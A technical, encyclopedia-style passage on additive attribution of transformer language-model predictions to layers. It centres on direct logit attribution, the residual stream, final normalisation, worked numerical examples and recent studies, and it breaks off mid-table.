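# Additive attribution of transformer outputs to layers

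## The residual stream, the readout and contributions that add up

Additive attribution to layers is a group of methods in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Each method gives every layer of a transformer language model a positive or negative score for a single prediction, so that the scores sum to the difference between the prediction and some starting point. For example, if a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", an additive method might attribute most of the preference for "Paris" to a few layers in the upper half of the network and give the last layer a negative score.

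The methods depend on the fact that each transformer layer computes a vector and adds it to the state it receives, rather than replacing that state as layers in many neural networks do. The final state, which the model turns into a prediction, is therefore a sum with one term per layer. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this running sum the residual stream and made it central to their account of transformers. They remark that such a purely additive state is rare, since even the most similar architectures, the residual networks used for images, apply a nonlinear function to theirs.

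The sum is exact, but the model then divides the summed vector by a measure of its size and puts the result through an exponential function. Neither step is additive, and much of the disagreement between methods comes from them.

### From tokens to a final state

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In a decoder-only transformer, such as a GPT-style model, the computation at each token position can use only that position and earlier ones. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole computation, which is outlined below.

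The model looks up the current token in a table and retrieves a vector of $d$ numbers, the embedding $x_0$. According to Elhage and colleagues, $d$ is in the hundreds for small models and in the tens of thousands for large ones. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position.

Next comes a stack of $L$ layers, each of which usually has an attention block followed by an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron). An attention block contains several heads. At position $i$, each head calculates a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ for the current position and every earlier one, multiplies the vectors at those positions by a learned matrix, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

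$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}.$$

Information moves between positions only in the attention blocks. Standard code stacks the results of all heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, which hides the additive structure. Elhage and colleagues point out that the output is the same if the matrix is cut into one slice per head, each head's result is multiplied by its slice, and the products are added. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and multiplies by a second matrix, so its output is also a sum, with one term per neuron. An analyst who finds layers too coarse can therefore split the same total over heads or neurons.

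In modern transformers, both kinds of block take a normalised copy of the stream as input, and the normalisation leaves the stream itself unchanged. Early transformers normalised after each block instead, which rescaled the stream at every step.

The vector that a layer, block or head adds to the stream is its write. If $w_l$ is the write of layer $l$, then $x_l = x_{l-1} + w_l$, and so

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l .$$

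This sum includes the embedding, which is easy to omit. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a study of how language models react when a layer is disabled, gives the final state as a sum of attention and MLP outputs alone, leaving out the embedding. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) includes it and uses the identity to check its own accounting of contributions.

Only another write can remove what a layer has written to the stream. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this by reading what an earlier layer wrote and adding its negative. The sum is still exact in such a case, but it contains two large terms that cancel, so a large write may leave little trace in the final state.

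### The readout

Three operations turn the final state into probabilities: a last normalisation, the unembedding and the softmax. Together they make up the readout.

The normalisation comes in two common versions:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{rms}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

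Here $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $d$ entries of $x$, $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\gamma$, $\beta$ and the gain $g$ are learned vectors. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed the second version, RMSNorm, on the hypothesis that subtracting the mean contributes little. In their tests, RMSNorm gave comparable results and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent, depending on the model. Language models such as Llama 2 have adopted it. The two versions agree, apart from the learned shift $\beta$, when the entries of $x$ average zero.

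Because $\mathrm{rms}(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\mathrm{rms}(x)$ for positive $\alpha$, scaling the whole stream up or down does not change the output of RMSNorm. The readout therefore depends on the proportions among the stream's entries, not on its overall size. For example, a layer that wrote an exact copy of the current stream would double it without changing the readout's output.

The unembedding holds one vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. The token's logit, its raw score, is the dot product of that vector with the normalised state, and the softmax turns logits into probabilities:

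$$z_t = u_t \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x_L), \qquad p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}} .$$

It follows that $\log(p_A/p_B) = z_A - z_B$. Explaining this logit difference is often better than explaining a single logit, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. McGrath and colleagues instead remove this arbitrary constant by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary.

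Ferrando and colleagues leave the final normalisation out of their main decomposition, so the logit splits directly along the residual sum, as $u_t \cdot x_0 + \sum_l u_t \cdot w_l$. Including the normalisation would divide every term by a number that depends on all the writes together. Direct logit attribution, the best-known additive method, treats that number as a constant.

### A two-layer example

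In an example small enough to compute by hand, the residual stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, with unembedding vectors $u_A = (2,0)$ and $u_B = (0,2)$. The final normalisation is RMSNorm with gain 1. On one prompt, the embedding is $(1,1)$, layer 1 adds $(6,0)$ and layer 2 adds $(0,-2)$, so the final state is $(7,-1)$.

The table shows the result of applying the readout to the stream at each stage. After layer 1, for instance, the stream is $(7,1)$ and its root mean square is $\sqrt{(49+1)/2} = 5$. The normalised vector is $(1.4, 0.2)$, and the logits are 2.8 for A and 0.4 for B.

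| Stage | Stream | rms | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit difference | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| After layer 1 | (7, 1) | 5 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.917 |
| After layer 2 | (7, −1) | 5 | 2.8 | −0.4 | 3.2 | 0.961 |

Even in this small example, B's logit drops from 2.0 to 0.4 although layer 1 writes nothing along B's direction. The write along A's direction raises the divisor from 1 to 5, and the divisor applies to both coordinates. For the same reason, A's logit rises by less than half even though A's coordinate grows sevenfold.

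### Models that weight their writes

Some current models don't use the plain sum, in which every write enters with a coefficient of one. In *Attention Residuals*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this sum standard in modern language models but argue against it, saying that the stream grows with depth and progressively dilutes each layer's contribution. In their design, each layer takes a weighted mixture of earlier outputs as its input. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) writes a version of this mixture as $h_s = \sum_i \pi_{s,i}\, y_i$, where $y_0$ is the embedding, the other $y_i$ are the outputs of earlier blocks, and the weights $\pi_{s,i}$ come from a softmax over those sources. According to Kimi's announcement (2026), Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses the design.

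DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, took another route. Its models carry several residual streams side by side, stacked as the rows of a matrix $X_l$, and update them by

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l),$$

where $F_l$ is the layer, $A_l$ combines the streams into one input, $C_l$ distributes the output over the streams and $B_l$ mixes the streams with one another. Unrolling the recursion still gives a sum with one term per layer, but each layer's output now arrives multiplied by its own $C_l$ and by every later mixing matrix.

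In both designs, the weights depend on the input. Recording the weights from the actual forward pass and treating them as constants makes the sum exact, but the attribution then misses any effect a write had by changing the weights. The divisor in RMSNorm already causes this problem in ordinary models, and the newer architectures add to it.

### Levels and increments

One might try to measure how much each layer contributed to the output by applying the readout to every intermediate state. This method is called the logit lens, and McGrath and colleagues trace it to a 2020 post by the writer nostalgebraist. It can always be applied because, as *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) stresses, the readout contains no attention or MLP and accepts any single vector of the right length. The last two columns of the table above are logit-lens values.

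Nguyen calls such a value a level. It is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing, and it reflects the embedding and every write so far. Levels are not shares of a total, so their sum has no meaning. In the example, the three probabilities are 0.500, 0.917 and 0.961, which add up to 2.378. Levels can also fall from one layer to the next, because a layer can lower the probability.

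Additive attribution requires an increment for each layer, which is the amount that layer added. A layer's increment to the residual stream is its write, $w_l$. Its increment to the output has no equally obvious definition, because the readout divides by the stream's size and exponentiates, so the effect of adding $w_l$ depends on what else is in the stream. Attribution methods use different conventions to assign an output increment to each write.

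### Baselines

An increment is measured from a reference state, called the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the usual reason for having one: when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. Their work concerns a network's input features. They suggest an all-black picture as the baseline for images and a zero embedding vector for text. They advise choosing a baseline at which the prediction is close to zero, so that the scores can be treated as shares of the output itself.

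Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, lists the common baselines as the zero vector, the mean of the data, a random training example and a purpose-made reference such as a blurred image or a paraphrased sentence. According to the survey, most additive methods divide up the difference between the model's prediction for the input and its prediction for the baseline.

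The natural baselines for layers are slightly different. One is the embedding, which amounts to setting all writes to zero. In the example, that leaves a logit difference of 3.2 to distribute over the two layers, or $0.961 - 0.500 = 0.461$ in probability. Another is the empty stream, with the embedding counted among the contributors. RMSNorm's formula gives zero divided by zero for a zero vector, so this baseline works cleanly only once the divisor is a constant. Nguyen uses a third, the mean of the stream over the positions in the sequence. None of these is the correct one. Two analysts with different baselines are dividing up different totals, so their scores can differ without either having made a mistake.

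### Completeness and linearity

Two formal properties come up repeatedly in arguments for one attribution method over another. Both come from work on input features, but they also apply to layers if we treat the layers' writes as the inputs to $F(w_1, \dots, w_L) = f(x_0 + \sum_l w_l)$, where $f$ is the readout. Each write is a vector, so its score is the sum of the scores of its $d$ entries.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, who go on to prove that methods with both properties can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model, write an attribution method as $\Phi(f, \mu, x)$. The arguments are the function $f$, a baseline $\mu$, which may be a whole probability distribution over inputs, and the input $x$ with its $p$ features. The method is complete if, for all functions, baselines and inputs,

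$$f(x) - \bar{f}_\mu = \sum_{j=1}^{p} \Phi(f,\mu,x)_j,$$

where $\bar{f}_\mu$ is the average output of $f$ over inputs drawn from the baseline $\mu$.

The version for Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, has a single baseline point $x'$:

$$\sum_i A_i(x, x', F) = F(x) - F(x').$$

This is the case where $\mu$ puts all its probability on $x'$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) argue in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score, so a score of 0.3 stands for 0.3 of the change in output.

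Some plausible methods fail this test. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline $x=0$ and the input $x=2$, but it is flat from $x=1$ onward, so a method that multiplies the gradient at the input by the input gives a score of zero. But completeness by itself is easy to achieve, since a rule that assigned the entire change to the last layer and nothing to the others would be complete.

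Linearity is about what happens when the function under explanation changes. In the form used for Integrated Gradients, for any two functions $F$ and $G$ and numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$A(x, x', aF + bG) = a\,A(x, x', F) + b\,A(x, x', G).$$

A layer's score for the logit difference between A and B therefore equals its score for A's logit minus its score for B's. No such rule connects scores for logits with scores for probabilities, because a probability is not a weighted sum of logits.

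Bilodeau and colleagues use a narrower condition. Suppose the function is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f^{(j)}(x_j)$, so that the features do not interact. Then a linear method must satisfy

$$\Phi(f,\mu,x)_j = \Phi(f^{(j)},\mu_j,x_j),$$

where $\mu_j$ is the baseline distribution of feature $j$ alone. Each feature receives the score it would receive if its own function were the whole model. The broader form implies this one for a method that also satisfies what Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call dummy, the requirement that a feature with no influence on a function scores zero for it. Splitting $f$ into its parts by linearity gives feature $j$ one score per part, and dummy sets all of them to zero except the one from $f^{(j)}$.

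Together, completeness and linearity determine the scores for any function without interactions. Completeness applied to the single feature $j$ requires a score of $f^{(j)}(x_j)$ minus the average of $f^{(j)}$ at the baseline. This result covers a logit with a constant divisor, with the writes as features. Logits with their real divisor and probabilities both involve interactions, so more than one method can satisfy the two properties for them.

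The word "linear" is also used in a second sense. When McGrath and colleagues write that fixing the normalisation makes each layer's effect on the logits linear, they mean that a layer's score is proportional to the vector it writes, so doubling the vector doubles the score. The linearity axiom, which Integrated Gradients satisfies, does not require this. For $F(x) = x^2$ with baseline 0, every complete method, including Integrated Gradients, must give the only feature a score of $x^2$, so doubling the input quadruples the score.

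### Direct and total effects

An attribution divides up an output that the model has already produced, whereas an intervention changes something inside the model and measures the effect. Sarpong and Commey warn that confusing the two is a major source of misreading.

A write can reach the output along two kinds of route. It stays in the stream and arrives at the readout as it is, and it also feeds into later layers, which may write something different because of it. The total effect of altering a write counts both. In the notation of McGrath and colleagues, changing a quantity $Z$ inside the model from its actual value $z$ to $z'$ has the total effect

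$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(\mathrm{do}(Z=z')) - Y(\mathrm{do}(Z=z)),$$

where $Y$ is the output and "do" means that the experimenter imposes the value and lets everything downstream recompute. For the direct effect the experimenter imposes $z'$ as well but puts every later write back to its original value, so that the change reaches the output only through the stream. The new value might be a vector of zeros, or the write that the same layer produced on a different prompt. Under this sign convention, taking away a write that helped a token has a negative effect on its logit.

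When McGrath and colleagues calculate direct effects, they also hold the divisor of the final normalisation at its original value. This is a separate choice from restoring the later writes, since one could restore them all and still let the readout compute a new divisor for the altered stream.

A layer can directly affect the next-token prediction only through what it adds to the residual stream at the last token position. It may do something important at an earlier position, such as the name of a country, but the result reaches the last position only when an attention head moves it there. The result then appears in the residual sum under that head's layer.

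The two-layer example gives enough information to compute direct effects but not total effects. It specifies what layer 2 wrote on this prompt, where it received the stream $(7,1)$. The total effect of deleting layer 1's write also depends on what layer 2 would write if it received $(1,1)$ instead, which the example does not specify.

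## Splitting a logit into the contributions of layers

Direct logit attribution (DLA) scores each layer's write by how much it adds to a token's logit. It fixes the divisor of the final normalisation at the value the model computed for the prompt. This makes the map from the final state to the logits linear, so DLA can split a logit into one score per layer using a single forward pass.

### The calculation

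Suppose a model ends with RMSNorm, and let $s = \mathrm{rms}(x_L)$ be the divisor on one particular prompt. Some models also add a fixed bias $b_t$ to each token's logit. The logit of token $t$ is then

$$z_t = u_t \cdot \left(g \odot \frac{x_L}{s}\right) + b_t .$$

The gain $g$ multiplies each coordinate by a fixed number, and the result is the same whether the multiplication applies to the state or to the token's vector. One can therefore fold the gain into the unembedding by defining $\tilde u_t = g \odot u_t$. The next step is to run the model, record $s$ and all the writes, and put the residual sum in place of $x_L$:

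$$z_t = \frac{\tilde u_t \cdot x_0}{s} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\tilde u_t \cdot w_l}{s} + b_t .$$

The score of layer $l$ is its term in this sum, and it is proportional to the write. The score is high when the write is long and points along the token's vector, and zero when the two are at right angles. *Logit Prisms* (Nguyễn, 2024) combines the gain, the divisor and the unembedding into one matrix, which turns any write into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

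In the two-layer example, the gain is 1, there is no bias and $s = 5$. Layer 1 writes $(6,0)$ and A's vector is $(2,0)$, so layer 1 contributes $12/5 = 2.4$ to A's logit. The table gives all the contributions. Its last two columns replace the raw logit with A's logit minus B's and with A's logit minus the average of the two.

| Term | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit difference | Centred logit of A |
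|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Layer 2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 2.8 | −0.4 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

The embedding contributes only 0.4 to A's logit under DLA, although the logit lens gave 2.0 at that stage. This is because the lens divides the embedding by its own root mean square, 1, while DLA divides every term by the final root mean square, 5.

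LayerNorm needs one more step, because it subtracts the mean of the entries before dividing. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the analyst can subtract each write's mean from that write and continue as before. LayerNorm's learned shift $\beta$ adds the same amount, $u_t \cdot \beta$, to the logit on every prompt, so the analyst includes it in the bias.

Terms that belong to no layer are easy to leave out in practice. *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), a code listing from the interpretability library TransformerLens, shows several places where this can happen. The library's scoring function divides each write by the recorded scale and takes the dot product with the token's unembedding vector. It doesn't multiply by the gain, so the scores are correct only if the user has already folded the gain into the unembedding. It also leaves out $b_t$, so the scores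 sum to the logit minus the bias. An attention block can also have a bias vector, which is added to the sum of its heads' outputs, so the heads' scores don't sum to the block's score. In its finest decomposition, the library combines these internal biases in a separate row, next to the rows for the token embedding and, in models that have one, the position embedding.

Adding up the scores and comparing the total with the model's actual logit catches most such mistakes. The identity is exact when the divisor comes from the real forward pass and no term is missing, although some papers, such as *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), write it with an "approximately equal" sign. A gap therefore points to numerical rounding or a bookkeeping error. In one example on Qwen3.5-2B, *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports scores that add up to more than the true logit difference of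 4.31.

### Where the method comes from

Several of the papers discussed here trace DLA to Elhage and colleagues, who studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, ignoring normalisation and biases. They started with a transformer with no layers, which multiplies the current token's embedding by the unembedding. It can therefore only learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". A model with one attention layer has the same direct term plus one term for each head. A model with two layers also has terms for pairs of heads, in which a second-layer head moves what a first-layer head wrote. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the whole model in this way to obtain a sum of paths from input tokens to logits.

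In the same work, they plotted the "logit effect" of an induction head, a head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. The logit effect is the dot product of the head's output with the unembedding vector of the next token. This is DLA applied to a single head, without the normalisation.

The full expansion into paths grows quickly with depth. The number of heads is proportional to the number of layers, but the number of pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers, and the number of triples with the cube. Nguyễn avoids this growth by treating each component separately, as DLA does in general. DLA measures only what each write adds at the readout, without tracing how the write was computed. A late layer therefore receives full credit for a write even if it only passed on something an earlier layer had computed.

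### Heads, source positions and neurons

Anything that splits a write into a sum also splits its score, since the score is proportional to the write. Attention blocks therefore split into heads and source positions, and MLP blocks into neurons. If head $h$ gives position $j$ the weight $\alpha_{hj}$ and moves the vector $v_{hj}$ from there into the stream, that position contributes

$$\frac{\alpha_{hj}\; \tilde u_t \cdot v_{hj}}{s}$$

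to the logit through that head. If neuron $k$ of an MLP block has activation $m_k$ and output vector $d_k$, its share is

$$\frac{m_k\; \tilde u_t \cdot d_k}{s}.$$

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) emphasises that the two formulas have the same form, a set of weights applied to a set of vectors. But $d_k$ is a fixed parameter of the model, so a neuron favours the same tokens on every prompt, up to the sign of its activation, and only the strength varies. The vector $v_{hj}$, by contrast, depends on what the stream contained at position $j$. That stream may already hold information from earlier tokens, so a score for the position of "France" is not the same as a score for the input word "France".

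Nguyễn applied these splits to gemma-2b, an 18-layer model from Google. On a prompt asking for the capital of France, the attention block of layer 15 separated "Paris" from eight other capitals much more clearly than the attention blocks of neighbouring layers. Splitting that block by head and source position traced much of the effect to one head and the position of "France". On the prompt "7+2=", the MLP block of layer 16 gave 9 a far higher score than any other digit. Most of the block's 16,384 neurons were inactive, and none of the highest-scoring ones singled out 9 by itself. One distinguished odd digits from even ones, another raised the score of 7, a third lowered it, and two produced wave-like patterns over the digits, but the sum of their scores was highest for 9. A list of the highest-scoring neurons would therefore not have explained the answer without their scores for the other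 digits.

Splitting a logit into the contributions of every neuron in a model takes a lot of memory if the program stores each neuron's full output vector. TransformerLens can instead compute the dot product of each vector with the token's direction and store only that number.

The same pieces can also be scored in other ways. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) split attention and MLP outputs like this in *ACE*, a method for editing facts stored in models, but they score each piece by how much it raises the log-probability of the answer. They describe these scores as approximately additive, whereas logit scores add up exactly.

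### Raw logit, centred logit or logit difference

In the worked example, layer 2 scores 0 on A's logit but 0.8 on the logit difference, because it lowers B's logit. This raises the probability of A from 0.917 to 0.961, an effect that the column for A's logit doesn't show. Layer 1 scores 2.4 in both columns because it writes nothing along B's direction.

The raw logit can mislead in this way because any number $c$ that a write adds to every logit cancels in the softmax:

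$$\frac{e^{z_t + c}}{\sum_r e^{z_r + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{z_t}}{e^c \sum_r e^{z_r}} = p_t .$$

A raw score mixes this inert part with the part that matters.

The raw scores can even change without any change in the model's behaviour. Suppose we add the vector $(0,1)$ to both unembedding vectors in the example, so that $u_A = (2,1)$ and $u_B = (0,3)$. Both final logits fall by 0.2, and the probabilities stay the same. But layer 2's score for A moves from 0 to $-0.4$, so a layer that seemed irrelevant to A now seems to lower A's logit. Layer 2's score on the logit difference is still 0.8.

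He and colleagues cover these options with one scheme, in which the analyst chooses a coefficient $a_t$ for each token and splits the combined score $\sum_t a_t z_t$. Layer $l$ contributes $q \cdot w_l / s$, where $q = \sum_t a_t \tilde u_t$. If the coefficients sum to zero, the score is called a contrast, and any amount common to all logits cancels. A raw logit isn't a contrast, because it has a single coefficient of 1. Contrasts include the logit difference, with coefficients 1 and −1, and the centred logit, which McGrath and colleagues used and which is A's logit minus the average over the whole vocabulary. The analyst can also compare one group of tokens with another, or the top token with a weighted average of selected competitors.

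The logit difference is the natural choice for a question with two clear answers. The TransformerLens documentation gives the example "John and Mary went to the shops, John gave a bag to", where the model should give "Mary" a higher logit than "John". A layer's score is then its contribution to the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. But the score depends on the chosen rival and measures only the layer's effect on the difference between the two logits. If an early layer adds 3 to the logits of both names and nothing to other words, it scores zero, even though it may be the reason the model produces a name at all. The documentation describes choosing the tokens as "both important and difficult".

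The centred logit would give that layer a score close to 3, because two names have little effect on an average over tens of thousands of tokens. It equals the token's log-probability minus the average log-probability over the vocabulary, so it needs no chosen rival. However, the average gives every token the same weight, so a write that pushes down thousands of already very unlikely tokens raises A's centred logit while barely changing A's probability. The logit difference is usually easier to interpret when there is a plausible rival, and the centred logit is a reasonable default when none stands out.

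Real models contain components that resemble layer 2. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a transformer that places digits in a grid of columns and boxes. It uses DLA to show that certain middle-layer heads lower the logits of digits already present in the part of the grid that the head tracks, and raise those of absent digits. Much of such a head's contribution to the right digit comes from lowering the logits of wrong digits, which would not show up in the right digit's raw logit.

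Nguyễn's example has the opposite problem, a large raw score that provides little information about the answer. The embedding contributed a large positive amount to the scores of the candidate capitals, and the first attention block contributed an equally large negative amount. Nguyễn suggests that this may happen because gemma-2b uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, so each input token predicts itself until a later write cancels the effect. That would explain a high score for the last word of the prompt. High scores for capitals that the prompt never mentions suggest that the token vectors also share a large component, which cancels when the capitals are compared with one another.

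Even a good contrast gives only a layer's net effect, which may combine opposing effects within the layer. He et al. split unembedding vectors into learned features, each shared by several related tokens. On a prompt ending "The appropriate next action is to", they compared the logits of "verify" and "assume". DLA attributed only 0.7 logits to the final layer. Features related to verifying and checking contributed 3.5 logits at that layer, but other features, including those for "assume" and similar verbs, cancelled most of that contribution.

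### Attribution in recent studies

Language models often use a word they have been told to avoid. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) examined this failure in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers numbered from 0 to 27. Rana gave the model 2,500 prompts, each with one obvious single-word answer, such as "The capital of France is", both with and without an instruction to avoid that word. The instruction counted as a failure if the model's top-ranked answer still contained the word, which happened on 624 prompts.

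Failures are more common when the model was very likely to say the word in the first place, so Rana compared prompts with similar starting probabilities. Among those where the word had a probability of at least 0.8 without the instruction, the last layer made these average contributions to the word's logit when the instruction was present:

| Outcome | Prompts | Attention block | MLP block |
|---|---|---|---|
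| Model avoided the word | 465 | −1.18 | +9.66 |
| Model used the word | 438 | −0.78 | +12.43 |

In both groups, the attention block lowered the forbidden word's logit and the MLP block raised it. Most of the gap between the groups comes from the MLP block, which contributed 2.77 logits more in failures, while attention contributed 0.40 more. Without the instruction, the contributions were nearly identical in the two groups, so the gap isn't just a pre-existing difference between easy and hard prompts.

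Some gap between the groups was inevitable, because Rana sorted the prompts by whether the word appeared. The attribution adds information about where the gap arises. The size of the gap is less certain, because the scores refer to the raw logit of the word's first token. If the MLP block had raised every token's logit by an extra 2.77 in failures, the table would look the same and no probability would have changed. Such a uniform increase cannot be the full explanation, because the word's average probability was 0.86 in failures and 0.22 in successes. But comparing the word's logit with that of the best permitted answer would have shown how much of the 2.77 was specific to the forbidden word.

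Rana tested that the attribution terms sum to the final logit and that the logit lens at the last layer reproduces the model's output. Such checks matter because mistakes are easy to miss. The first version of the paper applied the final normalisation twice at that layer, among other errors, and Rana reran every experiment for the revised version.

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) uses a logit difference instead. It studies 50 small transformers that classify elliptic curves, a type of equation from number theory, by a property called rank. Averaged over the models, the absolute contribution of the second layer's MLP block was 3.2 times that of the first layer's MLP block and 7.5 times that of an individual attention head. The factor of 7.5 exaggerates the contrast between MLP and attention because it compares a whole block with part of one. All the heads together accounted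 for less than 15 percent of the variance in the logits, which is a fairer measure. The paper then examines the neurons in the second layer's MLP block.

DLA can also guide changes to a model's behaviour. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses it to help models follow the system prompt, which the developer writes, when it conflicts with a user's request. The method splits the logit of the first answer token by head and source position, then adds up each head's contributions from each instruction separately. In heads where the user's instruction contributes more, it strengthens the vectors that the head takes from the system prompt and weakens those from the user's message. On one test with Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the share of answers that obeyed the system prompt from 6.8 to 83.5 percent. The increase depends on both the choice of heads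 and the edit, so it is only indirect evidence that the scores are accurate.

Zeng and colleagues leave out the final normalisation. Omitting the divisor does little harm here, because the divisor is the same positive number for every head at that position and cannot change which instruction contributes more. Omitting the gain is riskier, because the gain multiplies each coordinate by a different factor and can change a score's sign. The comparison is safe only if the unembedding vectors include the gain.

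### What the architecture must provide

The derivation requires that the final state be a sum of known vectors, and that the map from that state to the logits be linear when the analyst holds a few numbers from the forward pass constant. Most current language models meet both conditions, but some designs change the coefficients of the sum or add a nonlinear step at the end.

BERT, an influential model from 2018, is one of the early transformers that normalise after every addition to the stream. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, derived the sum for this case. Number the attention and MLP blocks from 1 to $N$, and let $g_n$ and $s_n$ be the gain and divisor of the normalisation after block $n$. The write $w_n$ then reaches the final state as

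$$\frac{g_n \odot g_{n+1} \odot \cdots \odot g_N}{s_n\, s_{n+1} \cdots s_N} \odot w_n .$$

The decomposition is still exact, and Mickus and colleagues confirmed it to within $10^{-7}$. But the coefficients differ from block to block. Suppose the two layers of the worked example made the same writes in a model that applied RMSNorm after each layer. The stream would be $(1.4, 0.2)$ after layer 1 and its normalisation. Adding $(0,-2)$ gives $(1.4, -1.8)$, whose root mean square is about 1.61. Layer 1's write has now been divided by both 5 and 1.61, and layer 2's only by 1.61. Their scores on the logit difference become 1.49 and 2.48, which reverses the ranking of the two layers.

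Biases also contribute more in BERT, because every normalisation adds a shift and subtracts a mean. Mickus and colleagues collected the biases and mean shifts into a separate term. They measured each term's share of the final vector by its dot product with that vector, divided by the vector's squared length, which makes the shares sum to one. In BERT-base, the biases and mean shifts made up as much as 23 percent of the output and the input embedding 4.5 percent, so scoring only the layers would miss a substantial part of the total.

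Other models could normalise a block's output just before adding it to the stream. The block's contribution is then the normalised vector, and the sum over blocks does not change. Only the split into heads or neurons needs an extra constant, the divisor of that normalisation.

He and colleagues report that the Gemma 4 models cap each logit $z$ by replacing it with $30 \tanh(z/30)$, which keeps it between −30 and 30. They left these models out of one comparison of methods because the cap is nonlinear. DLA can still split the logit before the cap. The cap preserves the order of the tokens, so the sign of a logit difference remains meaningful, but its size may not. For example, logits of 40 and 30 become 26.1 and 22.8, which shrinks their difference from 10 to about 3.3, while logits of 10 and 0 still differ by 9.6 after the cap. Adding the same amount to every logit before the cap therefore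 changes the probabilities, so the case for ignoring common shifts no longer holds exactly.

Designs that reweight the residual stream keep the readout linear but give each layer a coefficient of its own. In Attention Residuals, where a layer's input is a weighted mixture of earlier outputs, suppose the readout also takes such a mixture, with weight $\pi_l$ on the output $y_l$ of layer $l$. The layer's score is then $\pi_l\, \tilde u_t \cdot y_l / s$. If a row of weights $r$ merges DeepSeek-V4's parallel streams before the readout, and we number the layers from 0 to $L-1$, the score of layer $l$ is

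$$\left(r\, B_{L-1} \cdots B_{l+1}\, C_l\right) \frac{\tilde u_t \cdot F_l}{s},$$

where $F_l$ is the layer's output and the matrices are those in DeepSeek-V4's update rule. The expression in brackets is a single number, so the extra work is small once the program has recorded the matrices.

The scores are harder to interpret, though, because the same layer output can get a larger or smaller score depending on its coefficient. The weights in Attention Residuals sum to one, so putting more weight on one layer can shrink the scores of others even if their outputs don't change.

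## The final normalisation and the cost of freezing it

DLA treats the divisor of the final normalisation as a constant, but the divisor depends on every write in the stream. Under RMSNorm, if the embedding counts as write 0, the divisor $s$ satisfies

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{d}\left(\sum_{l=0}^{L} \lVert w_l\rVert^2 + 2\sum_{l<m} w_l\cdot w_m\right).$$

The second sum has a term for each pair of writes. A write that points the same way as the rest of the stream makes the divisor larger, and one that points the other way can make it smaller. The divisor scales the whole state, so one layer's write changes how much every other write adds to the logits. The same holds for LayerNorm if we first subtract each write's mean.

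### Frozen and live scale

Since DLA scores add up to the real logit, freezing the divisor is an assumption only when an analyst treats a layer's score as the amount the logit would fall if that layer's write were removed. The two would be equal if the divisor stayed the same, but removing a write generally changes it.

The alternative is to subtract the write from the final state and let the readout compute a new divisor. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, define the direct effect of a write in this way:

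$$\mathrm{DE}(w_l) = z(x_L) - z(x_L - w_l),$$

where $z$ is the logit or logit difference as a function of the final state. The calculation differs from DLA only in the divisor. A positive value means that the write helped, the reverse of McGrath and colleagues' sign convention.

In the two-layer example, the two methods give these scores for the logit difference:

| Write removed | Remaining stream | New divisor | New logit difference | Frozen-scale score (DLA) | Live-scale score |
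|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (6, −2) | 4.47 | 3.578 | 0 | −0.378 |
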